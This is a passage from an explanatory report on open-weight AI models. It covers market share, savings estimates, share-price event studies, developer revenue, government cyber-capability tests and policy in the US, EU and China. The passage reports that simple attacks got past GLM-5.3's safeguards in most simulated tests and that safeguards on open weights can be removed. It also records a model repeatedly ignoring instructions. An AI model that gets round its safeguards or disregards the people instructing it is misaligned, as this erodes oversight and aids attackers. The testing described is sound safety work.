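
If open-weight models cost 10% as much as closed ones, their share of usage brings in 18% of spending. The same formula gives 4% for 2025, which matches what Nagle and Yue measured. Open-weight models' share of spending may therefore have grown four- to sixfold in a year while remaining well under half.

OpenRouter is a small and unusual part of the market, however. Nagle and Yue estimate that it handled about 1% of it or less in 2025. Its customers are mostly developers who chose a service that makes switching easy. The data leaves out:

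- large companies that buy directly from a closed developer or through a cloud contract
- people who pay for a chatbot by subscription
- anyone who runs downloaded weights on private machines, including the hospitals and banks that supporters of open weights often mention
- customers who buy directly from a host

The first two groups use mostly closed models, and the third uses only open-weight ones. Nagle and Yue think that, on balance, open-weight models look more popular on OpenRouter than they are elsewhere. That is plausible for spending, but nobody can count the copies of open-weight models that people run privately.

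Few of the newer reports avoid this problem. Mozilla's September report adds a survey of about 1,400 developers, according to Tom's Hardware, but it takes its traffic figures from OpenRouter, as Juniper does. Because the three reports of this shift all rely on the same platform, they don't confirm it independently. Billing records would be better evidence. The Ramp AI index uses those of 70,000 companies, and Willison quotes its breakdown of spending on Anthropic's models, which is useful for a different reason discussed below.

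### The $24.8 billion estimate

Nagle and Yue's best-known result is that buyers could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by using open-weight models. For each closed model in each week, they looked for an open-weight model with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. Where they found one, they assumed that all of the closed model's tokens moved to it. They repeated the calculation with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing among several candidates.

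Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored 0.75 on the GPQA benchmark and cost $0.18 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 0.67 and cost $2.00. A customer processing a billion tokens would have saved $1,820 by using Qwen.

Across all such swaps, spending on OpenRouter fell by between 57% and 80%, with a median of 70.6%. Nagle and Yue then applied the median to an estimate of $35.1 billion for the whole market in 2025:

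$35.1 billion × 0.706 ≈ $24.8 billion

With other estimates of the market and other swaps, the result ranges from $20.1 billion to $48.3 billion.

The calculation holds prices fixed, which is its main weakness as a forecast. If most of the market moved to open-weight models, hosts would run short of chips and closed developers would cut their prices. It also assumes that a token from one model does as much work as a token from another, and that 1% of the market represents the rest. Nagle and Yue admit that part of the saving was available from cheaper closed models. They also don't call the buyers irrational. In their view, the number measures how much buyers value things that benchmarks and prices leave out. (Nagle is also affiliated with the Linux Foundation, one of the signatories of the July letter in favour of open weights. The assumptions are all in the paper, so readers can judge them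 without knowing that.)

A second calculation in the paper gets less attention but more directly addresses the effect of open weights so far. If open-weight models had not existed, and their users had bought the cheapest closed model of at least equal quality, spending would have been only 1.0% to 3.5% higher, or $350 million to $1.23 billion. The increase is small because few people used open-weight models in 2025 and cheap closed models were available. But this calculation also holds prices fixed. If open-weight models had been keeping closed models' prices down, everyone would have paid more without them, and neither calculation measures how much more.

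### Why buyers stay with dearer models

Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models were used 63% to 88% less than closed ones, after allowing for price and benchmark scores. They can't say why, and what to expect in the future depends on the reason.

One factor is quality that benchmarks don't measure. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the closed models' biggest improvements don't show up on public tests. Customers' accounts partly support this. Liu describes an entrepreneur in Los Angeles who runs Z.AI's GLM-5.2 on his own server and finds it as good as Claude for about 70% of his daily work. For the other 30%, cheaper tokens may not save money if a person has to correct the output.

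Switching also takes effort. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. The share of firms using more than one model rose from about 25% to 50% between mid-2023 and mid-2025, but most of those firms sent over 90% of their tokens to a single model. Customers of a new Sonnet model from Anthropic came mainly from the previous Sonnet.

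The Ramp figures suggest that companies are slow to switch models even when trust and quality can't explain the delay. In July 2026, companies spent 8.3% of their Anthropic budget on Sonnet 4.6 and only 3.6% on Sonnet 5, which was newer, better, somewhat cheaper and sold by the same company. Sonnet 5 had been out for a month, so many firms probably hadn't tested it yet. Companies spent 8.0% on Fable 5, Anthropic's best model, and 28.0% on the older and cheaper Opus 4.8, so price clearly matters to buyers of closed models as well.

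Trust matters most for Chinese models, which supplied much of the low-priced competition in Nagle and Yue's data. An American bank may object to a Chinese supplier even if it runs the model on its own machines and no data leaves them. Legal limits can push buyers toward Chinese models or away from them. Anthropic doesn't offer its services in China, but Liu describes a video creator in Chengdu who reaches Claude through a private network and a middleman. When Anthropic blocked his account, he moved to OpenAI's coding tool, which also uses a closed American model, although free Chinese models were available to him without these obstacles.

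The rise from 21% to 69% of tokens within about a year is evidence against the idea that trust or habit holds customers permanently, at least among OpenRouter's users. It better fits a mixture of quality and inertia, since both obstacles weaken as models improve and firms get time to test them. Existing customers may not have left closed models, though. Agents use enormous numbers of tokens, so a few new applications built on cheap models could account for much of the change.

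### What share prices can show

Share price movements seem to offer a quick answer to these questions, because investors have money at stake. On 17 July, the day K3 went on sale in China, shares in Zhipu (Z.AI) fell by 28.49% and shares in MiniMax by 15.62%, according to the Chinese business site TMTPost. Zhipu fell another 19.56% on the next trading day, for a two-day loss of about 42%. Nvidia lost 2.21%.

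DeepSeek released R1, a text-only model, on 20 January 2025. On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell by about 17%, cutting the company's value by nearly $600 billion, a record for a single day. Many commentators attributed the fall to investors expecting AI to need fewer chips. The shares rose about 9% the next day.

Economists use an event study to test explanations of this kind. They compare what a share did with what it would normally have done, given the movement of the market:

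abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's average drift and β is how strongly it usually moves with the market. Researchers estimate both from perhaps 120 trading days before the event, then compare the size of the abnormal return with that of the share's usual unexplained daily moves.

If α is zero and Nvidia had a β of 2 in January 2025, Nvidia should have fallen by 3% that day, because the S&P 500 fell by about 1.5%. That leaves an abnormal return of about −14%. If Nvidia's abnormal returns are ordinarily around 2.5% in size, this one was between five and six times as large, and chance is not a plausible explanation. For K3's launch, the only available benchmark is a chip index, which fell by 1.63%. With a β of 1.2, Nvidia should have fallen by 1.96%, which leaves only a quarter of a percentage point to explain. There is therefore almost no evidence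 that K3 frightened investors away from chips, and TMTPost also rejects that claim.

The choice of benchmark can hide an effect, though. Other chip makers' shares also fell heavily in January 2025, presumably for the same reason as Nvidia's, so Nvidia's abnormal return would have looked much smaller when measured against a chip index.

A large abnormal return shows that something happened. To name the cause, an event study also needs:

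- a date on which the news was new
- no other important news about the company within the same hours or days
- similar companies that the news should not affect, for comparison
- a reason to prefer one part of the news over another

The timing of the fall in Nvidia's share price weakens the case for linking it to DeepSeek. R1 had been public for four trading days before the fall, and DeepSeek had published V3's training cost in December. Investors may have reacted slowly, and the DeepSeek app became popular in the United States only the weekend before the fall. But an event study normally assumes that prices react quickly, and a researcher who chooses the event date because prices fell that day is certain to find a fall.

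Several things other than K3 could each have lowered Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices. TMTPost lists a general decline in Hong Kong technology shares, large gains in the preceding months, and the end of a lock-up, the period during which early shareholders aren't allowed to sell. If Hong Kong technology shares fell by 3% and Zhipu normally moves twice as much, the market would account for 6 of the 28 percentage points of Zhipu's fall. A researcher could test the lock-up explanation by checking exactly when each company's shareholders became free to sell, and could use minute-by-minute prices to see whether the fall began when Moonshot AI announced K3.

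K3 probably caused much of the fall in Zhipu's and MiniMax's share prices, since both fell far more than the market. Analysts at Goldman Sachs pointed to doubts about how long any Chinese developer can stay ahead. But the fall is poor evidence about the effect of open weights. Both companies publish weights themselves, so it doesn't show that open releases hurt closed developers. Nobody outside Moonshot AI could download K3 yet on 17 July, and a closed model as good as K3 might have hurt its rivals just as much.

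The release of the weights on 27 July would be a better but imperfect test. Investors already expected the weights, so only surprises should have moved share prices that day. One surprise was the licence, whose clause against large hosts protected Moonshot AI's income more than an MIT licence would have. If investors thought hosting K3 would be an important business, shares in companies that rent out computing power should have reacted to the clause.

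### Hosts and clouds

Open weights have clearly brought new companies into hosting. Demirer and colleagues count 27 companies serving models through OpenRouter at the start of 2025 and 90 at the end, mostly with open-weight models. The number of companies creating models rose from 43 to 85, and most of the newcomers published their weights. These counts are the best evidence of entry, and it is hard to see how so many companies could have entered with closed models.

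Hosts of open-weight models compete on price, but perhaps less than theory suggests. Nagle and Yue found that open-weight models with more hosts were cheaper, with a correlation of −0.23. The number of hosts therefore accounts for about 5% of the variation in price, and even this may be partly because small models are both cheap and easy to host. Closed models show no such pattern. For example, five services sold Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

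Demirer and colleagues also estimated that when one host cuts its price for a model by 10%, customers buy slightly more than 10% more tokens from it. Many customers apparently stay with their current host because of speed, reliability and habit. If they regarded all hosts of the same weights as interchangeable, nearly all of them would move to a cheaper one. The estimate covers only day-to-day changes, and customers may respond more over several months.

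The largest models favour larger companies. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerator chips for K3, which at $5 an hour each would cost $2.8 million a year even with no customers. DeepSeek-V3, a quarter of K3's size, had 16 hosts on OpenRouter in 2025, and K3 has 11. TMTPost argues that open weights have therefore moved profit from the weights to cloud services and infrastructure. The big cloud companies benefit either way, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell closed models in partnership with developers and can also host open-weight ones.

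It is still unknown whether small hosts or big clouds have gained more. A count of 90 hosts doesn't measure their size, and three of them could be serving most of the tokens. OpenRouter's public data doesn't show how many tokens each host serves. Most specialised hosts are private companies that don't publish accounts, so outsiders can't tell whether they are profitable or spending their investors' money.

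### Whether developers earn enough to continue

Moonshot AI has the most encouraging revenue figures among independent open-weight developers. Press reports put its annual recurring revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) above $100 million in March 2026, $200 million in April and $300 million in June. More than 70% of the June figure came from API sales, even though customers could get the weights of its earlier models free.

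Moonshot AI's revenue rate of $300 million a year is $25 million a month. Pretraining K3 probably cost between $20 million and $40 million at rental prices, or about one to two months of revenue. But most of that revenue has to pay for chips to serve customers, and pretraining is only part of what a model costs to develop. The company was also raising money at a valuation of around $30 billion, about a hundred times its yearly revenue, so investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet.

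In July, Moonshot AI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers after K3's launch because it couldn't serve them all. A developer without spare capacity loses little to rival hosts, since it couldn't have served those customers itself. Once it has enough chips to serve them, it does lose business to those hosts.

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to build an economic model of developers' choices. They estimate that the immediate benefits of publishing weights cover less than half of the immediate costs, and conclude that developers release weights for the sake of later gains. That inference depends on developers having judged the later gains correctly, because a start-up that gave away too much and went bankrupt would have made the same choices until then.

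Interconnects expects the leading closed developers to form an oligopoly like today's cloud market, while open-weight models create more value in total but divide the revenue among many companies. The forecast is consistent with data so far from OpenRouter, where open-weight models process most of the tokens but bring in a minority of the revenue. This outcome would be good for customers and for firms that build on free models, but the benefit to those who pay to train future models is less clear.

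Chinese developers may also have support that doesn't appear in their revenue. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi writes that it is probably impossible to work out how much they depend on state subsidies, and that open models depend partly on closed developers' spending if the claims about distillation are true. The survival of these companies is therefore weak evidence that giving away weights is a sound business. Zhipu and MiniMax have to publish accounts as listed companies, and comparing their research spending with their income from customers over a few years would provide better evidence than any valuation.

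## Safety tests, recorded misuse and government rules

Governments now test the strongest open-weight models within weeks of launch, and most of these tests are about hacking. Evidence on safety therefore arrives sooner than the accounts needed to settle the commercial questions, which will take years to appear.

### How K3 did in the government tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3 together in July 2026, while Moonshot AI still offered it only as a service. They published the results on 23 July, four days before the weights were released (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

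One of the tests, ExploitBench, uses 41 real security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model has to write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains that the score is the share of milestones reached, out of 16 per flaw, the highest being to run any program the attacker likes on the victim's machine. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. K3 never reached the highest milestone, which the US models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

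The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. Z.AI's GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June, averaged step 11, and the best US models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models finished it in six and seven.

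The 44-point gap on ExploitBench depends on which US models the institutes chose, and they didn't name them. CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier did name its models, with scores of 57.2 for Claude Mythos Preview, 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Claude Opus 4.8. According to The Decoder, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 there and 24.4 in the joint test, so the different set-ups perhaps shifted scores by three points. Allowing for that, K3 was only about ten points behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, which were both on general sale before K3.

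The institutes also switched off the US models' system-level safeguards, the filters that a developer runs around a model. The 76.2% therefore measures what those models can do without the filters, and an ordinary customer would get less. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the work. The comparison doesn't measure how much of this work a closed service would allow, which would matter to an attacker choosing between that service and K3.

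A single success in ten attempts is also a rough measurement. A model with a true success rate of 30% would have about a 15% chance of succeeding no more than once in ten attempts. The simulated network was an easy target because no one was defending it, setting off alarms carried no penalty, and its designers had deliberately included a path to the end.

### Four to seven months

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates the capability gap from such scores. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones that need ten years of experience. It also tested the models on the simulated networks. CAISI combined several benchmarks on one scale, as Epoch AI does with its general index. Epoch AI also has a separate index for cybersecurity. The newest result is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro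 performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, published on 8 December 2026.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Closed model at a similar level | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 |
| AISI, short tasks | DeepSeek V4 Pro (text only) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI, network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 |
| CAISI, all cyber tests | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 |
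| Barry, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | — | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, new network attacks | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found a general gap of about four months, so open-weight models seem to be somewhat further behind in hacking than in other work. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. Its figure of 4 to 7 months covers only the best open-weight model. On the network attack, DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model even when it was new.

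AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to bring out their best performance. They were also cheaper. At the developers' list prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 both always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 $15.17. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make more attempts with an open-weight model, which could make up for part of the difference in skill.

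### GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro

Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and several organisations have since found it much better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Japan's AI safety institute found that its ability to develop exploits had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). The security firm Irregular tested it on 13 multi-stage attacks. It completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests by Irregular, the model repeatedly ignored instructions.

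K3.1 Pro is the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's new simulated networks, which have stronger security than The Last Ones. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each difference is a single run, so the results show that the models are similar, not that K3.1 Pro is better. Neither model completed the most difficult network, which two newer OpenAI models had completed.

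K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks. AISI put the cost of each successful attack at about $42. If that covers only the successful runs, and failed runs cost the same, an attacker with a 30% success rate would spend about $140 per success, which is still very little for a break-in. AISI cautions that the result doesn't show either model could get into a well-defended network.

Open-weight models have therefore stayed roughly the same number of months behind closed models, while both have become more dangerous. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

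### What defenders can do with the gap

While only a closed model has a new hacking ability, its developer can let defenders use it first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic analysis by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that trusted defenders found more than 10,000 flaws in important software through a programme called Glasswing. GLM-5.3 followed about four months later, and Fasano and colleagues consider its ability to build complete exploits similar to Mythos Preview's.

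Finding a flaw protects nobody until the maker has fixed it and customers have installed the fix:

months of exposure = time to find + time to fix + time to install − gap

Suppose defenders need one month to find a flaw, the maker needs another to fix it, customers take eight months to install the fix, and open-weight models are five months behind. Customers are then exposed for five months. If they installed the fix within two months, they would all be safe a month before attackers got the model. For most organisations, faster installation would help more than an extra month or two of delay by open-weight developers.

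Even security fixes can help attackers, because a published fix shows where the flaw was. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this on Firefox in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Firefox's developers publish code changes some time before users receive the update. In the experiment, GLM-5.3 turned such changes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. No real users were attacked. The result suggests that software makers should shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, whatever governments decide about open weights.

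### Tests before release

Developers can run their own tests before releasing the weights, when the results could still change the decision to release. Since people can remove the safeguards once the weights are public, refusals in these tests are weak evidence of how the model will behave after release.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, its text-only open-weight models, in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as well-funded attackers and trained gpt-oss further to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The modified model was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3, which was below the level that OpenAI's safety policy treats as high risk. It might be slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it did not substantially advance what such models could do. OpenAI cited these findings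 in its decision to release the weights.

This is a much better test than asking the ordinary model dangerous questions, but the result will go out of date because it shows what OpenAI's team could get from gpt-oss with 2025 training methods and tools. People still have the files, and better methods may get more out of them. The test also compares gpt-oss with other open-weight models, a baseline that moves as new models are released, so small risks can add up over many releases.

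Meta evaluated Muse Spark Open under its Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, which covers the most severe risks. Meta reports that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and showed "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". The announcement includes no scores and doesn't mention whether Meta tested what the model could do after hostile training, as OpenAI did with its own model.

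Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, allowing two weeks for safety evaluation before publishing the weights under an MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, but never got past the safeguards of Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.AI and chose the attacks, so independent replication would be useful. However, AISI also found that the safeguards on recent open-weight models were little obstacle, and two weeks of evaluation were evidently not enough to fix this in GLM-5.3.

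*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot AI measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. Six weeks after that announcement, AISI reported that the model matched Mythos 5 on attacks against networks. These accounts can both be true, because breaking into a poorly secured network often takes known flaws, stolen passwords and persistence rather than a new exploit for a browser. If so, reducing the model's ability to write exploits did not prevent the kind of attack that a company is most likely to suffer.

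### Removing dangerous material from the training data

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by filtering the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with text-only models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. A filter first picked out documents with suspicious terms, and a small language model then classified the doubtful ones. The filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

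The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological weapons, and as well as unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models that had learned the material and then been trained to suppress it.

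The experiment has limits that matter for a model like K3:

- The filtered models could still use dangerous information that someone put in the prompt or that they found with a search tool. A model with a million-token window has room for several textbooks.
- 300 million tokens is less than a thousandth of the text the models had first learned from, so a determined group could go much further.
- The models were small and knew little biology to begin with. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from what remains.
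- The filter read only text. A multimodal model also learns from diagrams, scanned pages and video, which are harder to check.

Hacking is probably less suited to filtering than biology. A model has to learn how programs fail to write good ones, and much of what an attacker needs is ordinary programming knowledge. Removing this knowledge would make the model less useful.

Later results are more mixed. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic's Chen, Tucker and colleagues filtered a model's pretraining data and reduced its score on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed only a third of the model's margin above chance (2.9 of 8.7 points). The other scores hardly changed.

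*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to handle the mistakes that any data filter makes. The method steers dangerous knowledge into a separate set of weights during training and deletes those weights at the end. Recovering the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did with a method that removes knowledge after training. Nobody has published a comparable test on a model near K3's size, and only developers of such models could afford one.

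### What images and video add

Multimodal models can work out where a photo was taken from street signs, plants, buildings or the shape of a kerb. Journalists can use this ability to check war photos, but stalkers can also use it to find someone's house. In *Doxing via the Lens*, Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 multimodal models 500 photos of the kind people post online. The models were better than non-expert humans at finding the location.

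Some researchers have withheld weights for this reason. *PIGEON* (Haas, Skreta and colleagues, 2023) describes a specialised model that placed over 40% of its guesses worldwide within 25 kilometres of the right spot. The researchers kept the trained model private because of the risk to people's privacy. General-purpose models can now do much the same, so withholding the weights probably delayed that risk by a year or two. Epoch AI found that in September 2026 open-weight models were about seven months behind closed ones at understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture, which is a rough guide to how long such a delay can last.

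Surveillance could become much cheaper. At K3's $2.76 per hour of video, analyzing footage from 100 cameras for a day would cost about $6,600, compared with $36,000 for paying people $15 an hour to watch it. A government that runs the weights on its own chips would pay less and would not need anyone's permission. This is a projection, and a model that misses short events or mistakes one person for another would do the job badly, but its use could still harm people.

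One recorded case of misuse involved text. OpenAI reported in February 2025 that it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for anti-China protests in the West. They used ChatGPT to correct the tool's code and sales material, but the tool apparently ran on one of Meta's Llama models. Meta had no equivalent of an account ban to stop them from using their copy of Llama.

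### Sexual imagery

The best-documented harm from open weights involves image generators such as Stable Diffusion, which produce images from text. K3 and Muse Spark Open instead take images as input and write text.

Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, counted almost 35,000 downloadable versions of image generators that people had adapted to depict particular individuals. Of these versions, 96% depicted women. Users had downloaded them nearly 15 million times since late 2022. Not all the downloads led to sexual images, but many of the versions were clearly described as intended for that purpose. The targets included celebrities and private people with small followings.

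The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. The count includes only videos its analysts found. Better search may explain part of the rise, but an increase of more than 250-fold is hard to explain by better search alone.

Closed systems have caused this kind of harm too. In January 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, after X let users edit pictures of real people. Grok reached far more people at once than a program they had to install, but xAI was able to restrict the feature after a public outcry. Nobody can restrict the generators people have already downloaded, so laws about them mostly deal with the images. The US Take It Down Act of 2025,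 for example, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request.

These cases show that people misuse open weights on a large scale when the tool is easy to run at home and victims are easy to find. They provide little evidence about the marginal risk of the next multimodal language model, because it can't generate images.

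### Recorded attacks and recorded defences

Fewer recorded hacking cases involve open-weight models. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency team described malware that used Alibaba's text-only Qwen2.5-Coder to generate commands to run on victims' machines. The team linked the attack to a Russian military hacking group. The attackers accessed the model through Hugging Face instead of running it themselves, so a host could in principle have noticed and blocked their requests.

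In August 2025, the security firm ESET announced that it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, which ran on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Researchers at New York University then explained that it was their own prototype. People who count incidents need to check for such false reports. They also need to allow for missing cases, because an attacker who uses a private copy of a model leaves no logs with any developer, so some real attacks never become known.

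Recorded misuse of open-weight and closed models is difficult to compare because developers can't see the requests when other people run open-weight models on their own hardware. The largest publicly described case of AI-run espionage by late 2025 involved a closed model. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude against about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Anthropic knew because it could see the requests. A list of known incidents will therefore contain too few open-weight cases, and nobody knows how many are missing. For biological weapons, the public record contains tests of models' knowledge but no attacks using either kind of model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than US models, but it didn't check whether the answers were right.

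There is also some evidence that open-weight models help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when an OpenAI system breached it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. This illustrates the argument that security teams need models they can run themselves in an emergency. Z.AI, the developer of GLM-5.3, reports that the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, of which 1,097 were of medium or high severity and some were about 40 years old (SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026)).

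Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous models, replies in the same article that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Both arguments describe real defenders, since Hugging Face has engineers who can use a new model during an attack and most hospitals don't.

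Open weights have benefited research more clearly. AISI uses them for some of its safety work because that work requires looking inside a model. In October 2025, Google and Yale University described a text-only model for cell biology, built on Google's open-weight Gemma. It predicted that a certain drug would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system under particular conditions. Laboratory tests on human cells confirmed the prediction, though it is still a long way from a treatment.

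### The United States

American policy has mostly favoured open weights. President Biden ordered a study of them in October 2023, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration published it in July 2024 as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report advised against restricting open weights for now, because the evidence was too weak to show either that restrictions were needed or that they never would be. It recommended that the government keep collecting evidence on marginal risk and be ready to act if that risk changed.

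In January 2025, the US Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models but exempted published weights, on the ground that their benefits outweighed the risks for now. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May. Its AI Action Plan, released in July, encouraged open-weight models, partly so that companies and researchers worldwide who build on free models would use American ones.

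In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) notes that the order disclaims any licensing requirement but argues that it works like one in practice. The Next Web reports that the framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk and apparently doesn't cover open ones so far. If that is right, open models go unreviewed even though their developers, unlike those of closed models, can't correct a mistake after release.

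The same month, the government went further and ordered Anthropic under export controls to deny foreign nationals access to Mythos. Such an order works on a closed model because the developer controls each customer's access. By November, anyone in the world could download K3.1 Pro, which matches Mythos 5 on three of AISI's simulated networks. For that kind of attack, restricting the American model delayed foreign users' access to comparable capability by about five months.

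Testing before release also needs the developer's cooperation, and an American order can't compel a company in Beijing to give it. The joint assessment of K3 appeared before the weights only because Moonshot AI sold access first. AISI published its K3.1 Pro results 34 days after the company had promised to release the weights.

### The European Union

The EU AI Act's binding rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Developers have to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act exempts open-source models from most of the documentation, on the reasoning that publishing the weights and a description of the design already gives others what they need. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

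Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, an open-source licence must let anyone use, change and pass on the model. A developer loses the exemption for open-source models if some commercial users need a separate agreement. The licences for K3 and Muse Spark Open both have such a condition, so neither model should qualify. MiMo-V2.6-Pro should qualify because its MIT licence has no such condition.

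Models with "systemic risk" are not exempt from these duties. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The rule of six from the section on training costs shows roughly which models exceed this threshold.

| Model | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁵? |
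|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (text only) | 14.8 trillion | 0.33 × 10²⁵ | no |
| Kimi K3, if trained on as much as K2 | 15.5 trillion | 0.97 × 10²⁵ | just below |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 20 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | yes |
| Llama 3.1 405B (text only) | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | yes |

K3 is almost certainly above the threshold, because the computing used for reinforcement learning counts too. But the table shows that computing power is a poor measure of danger. Llama 3.1, from 2024, is furthest above the threshold but would score far below K3 on any of the hacking tests. Sparse designs and better training methods let developers build stronger models with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually fails to cover more of the models it was meant for. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and may have to do so more often.

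Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That gives Meta a strong reason to comply, but it matters less to a company with few European customers. People who modify a model take on a developer's duties only if they use more than about a third of the computing used to train the original, which for K3 would be around 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Someone who removes the safeguards needs far less than that, so dealing with them falls to the criminal law.

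### China

China's national policy supports open weights. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 calls for international open-source communities and wider sharing of technology, especially with developing countries. Free models bring Chinese companies foreign users who might not trust a Chinese online service, and they make it harder for American companies to set the standards alone.

China's binding rules apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. Under interim measures in force since August 2023, providers must register their models, pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion, and keep illegal content out of the answers. The measures don't apply to research or to products that the Chinese public can't use. Moonshot AI therefore has to satisfy regulators before it launches a chatbot in mainland China, but the measures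 don't require a licence to publish weights for the rest of the world.

The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, non-binding guidance from September 2025, warns that flaws in an open base model spread to the products built on it and that criminals can adapt such models. Z.AI's two-week delay and Moonshot AI's reduction of K3.1 Pro's exploit skills suggest that developers take some of these risks seriously, or at least expect that their government might.
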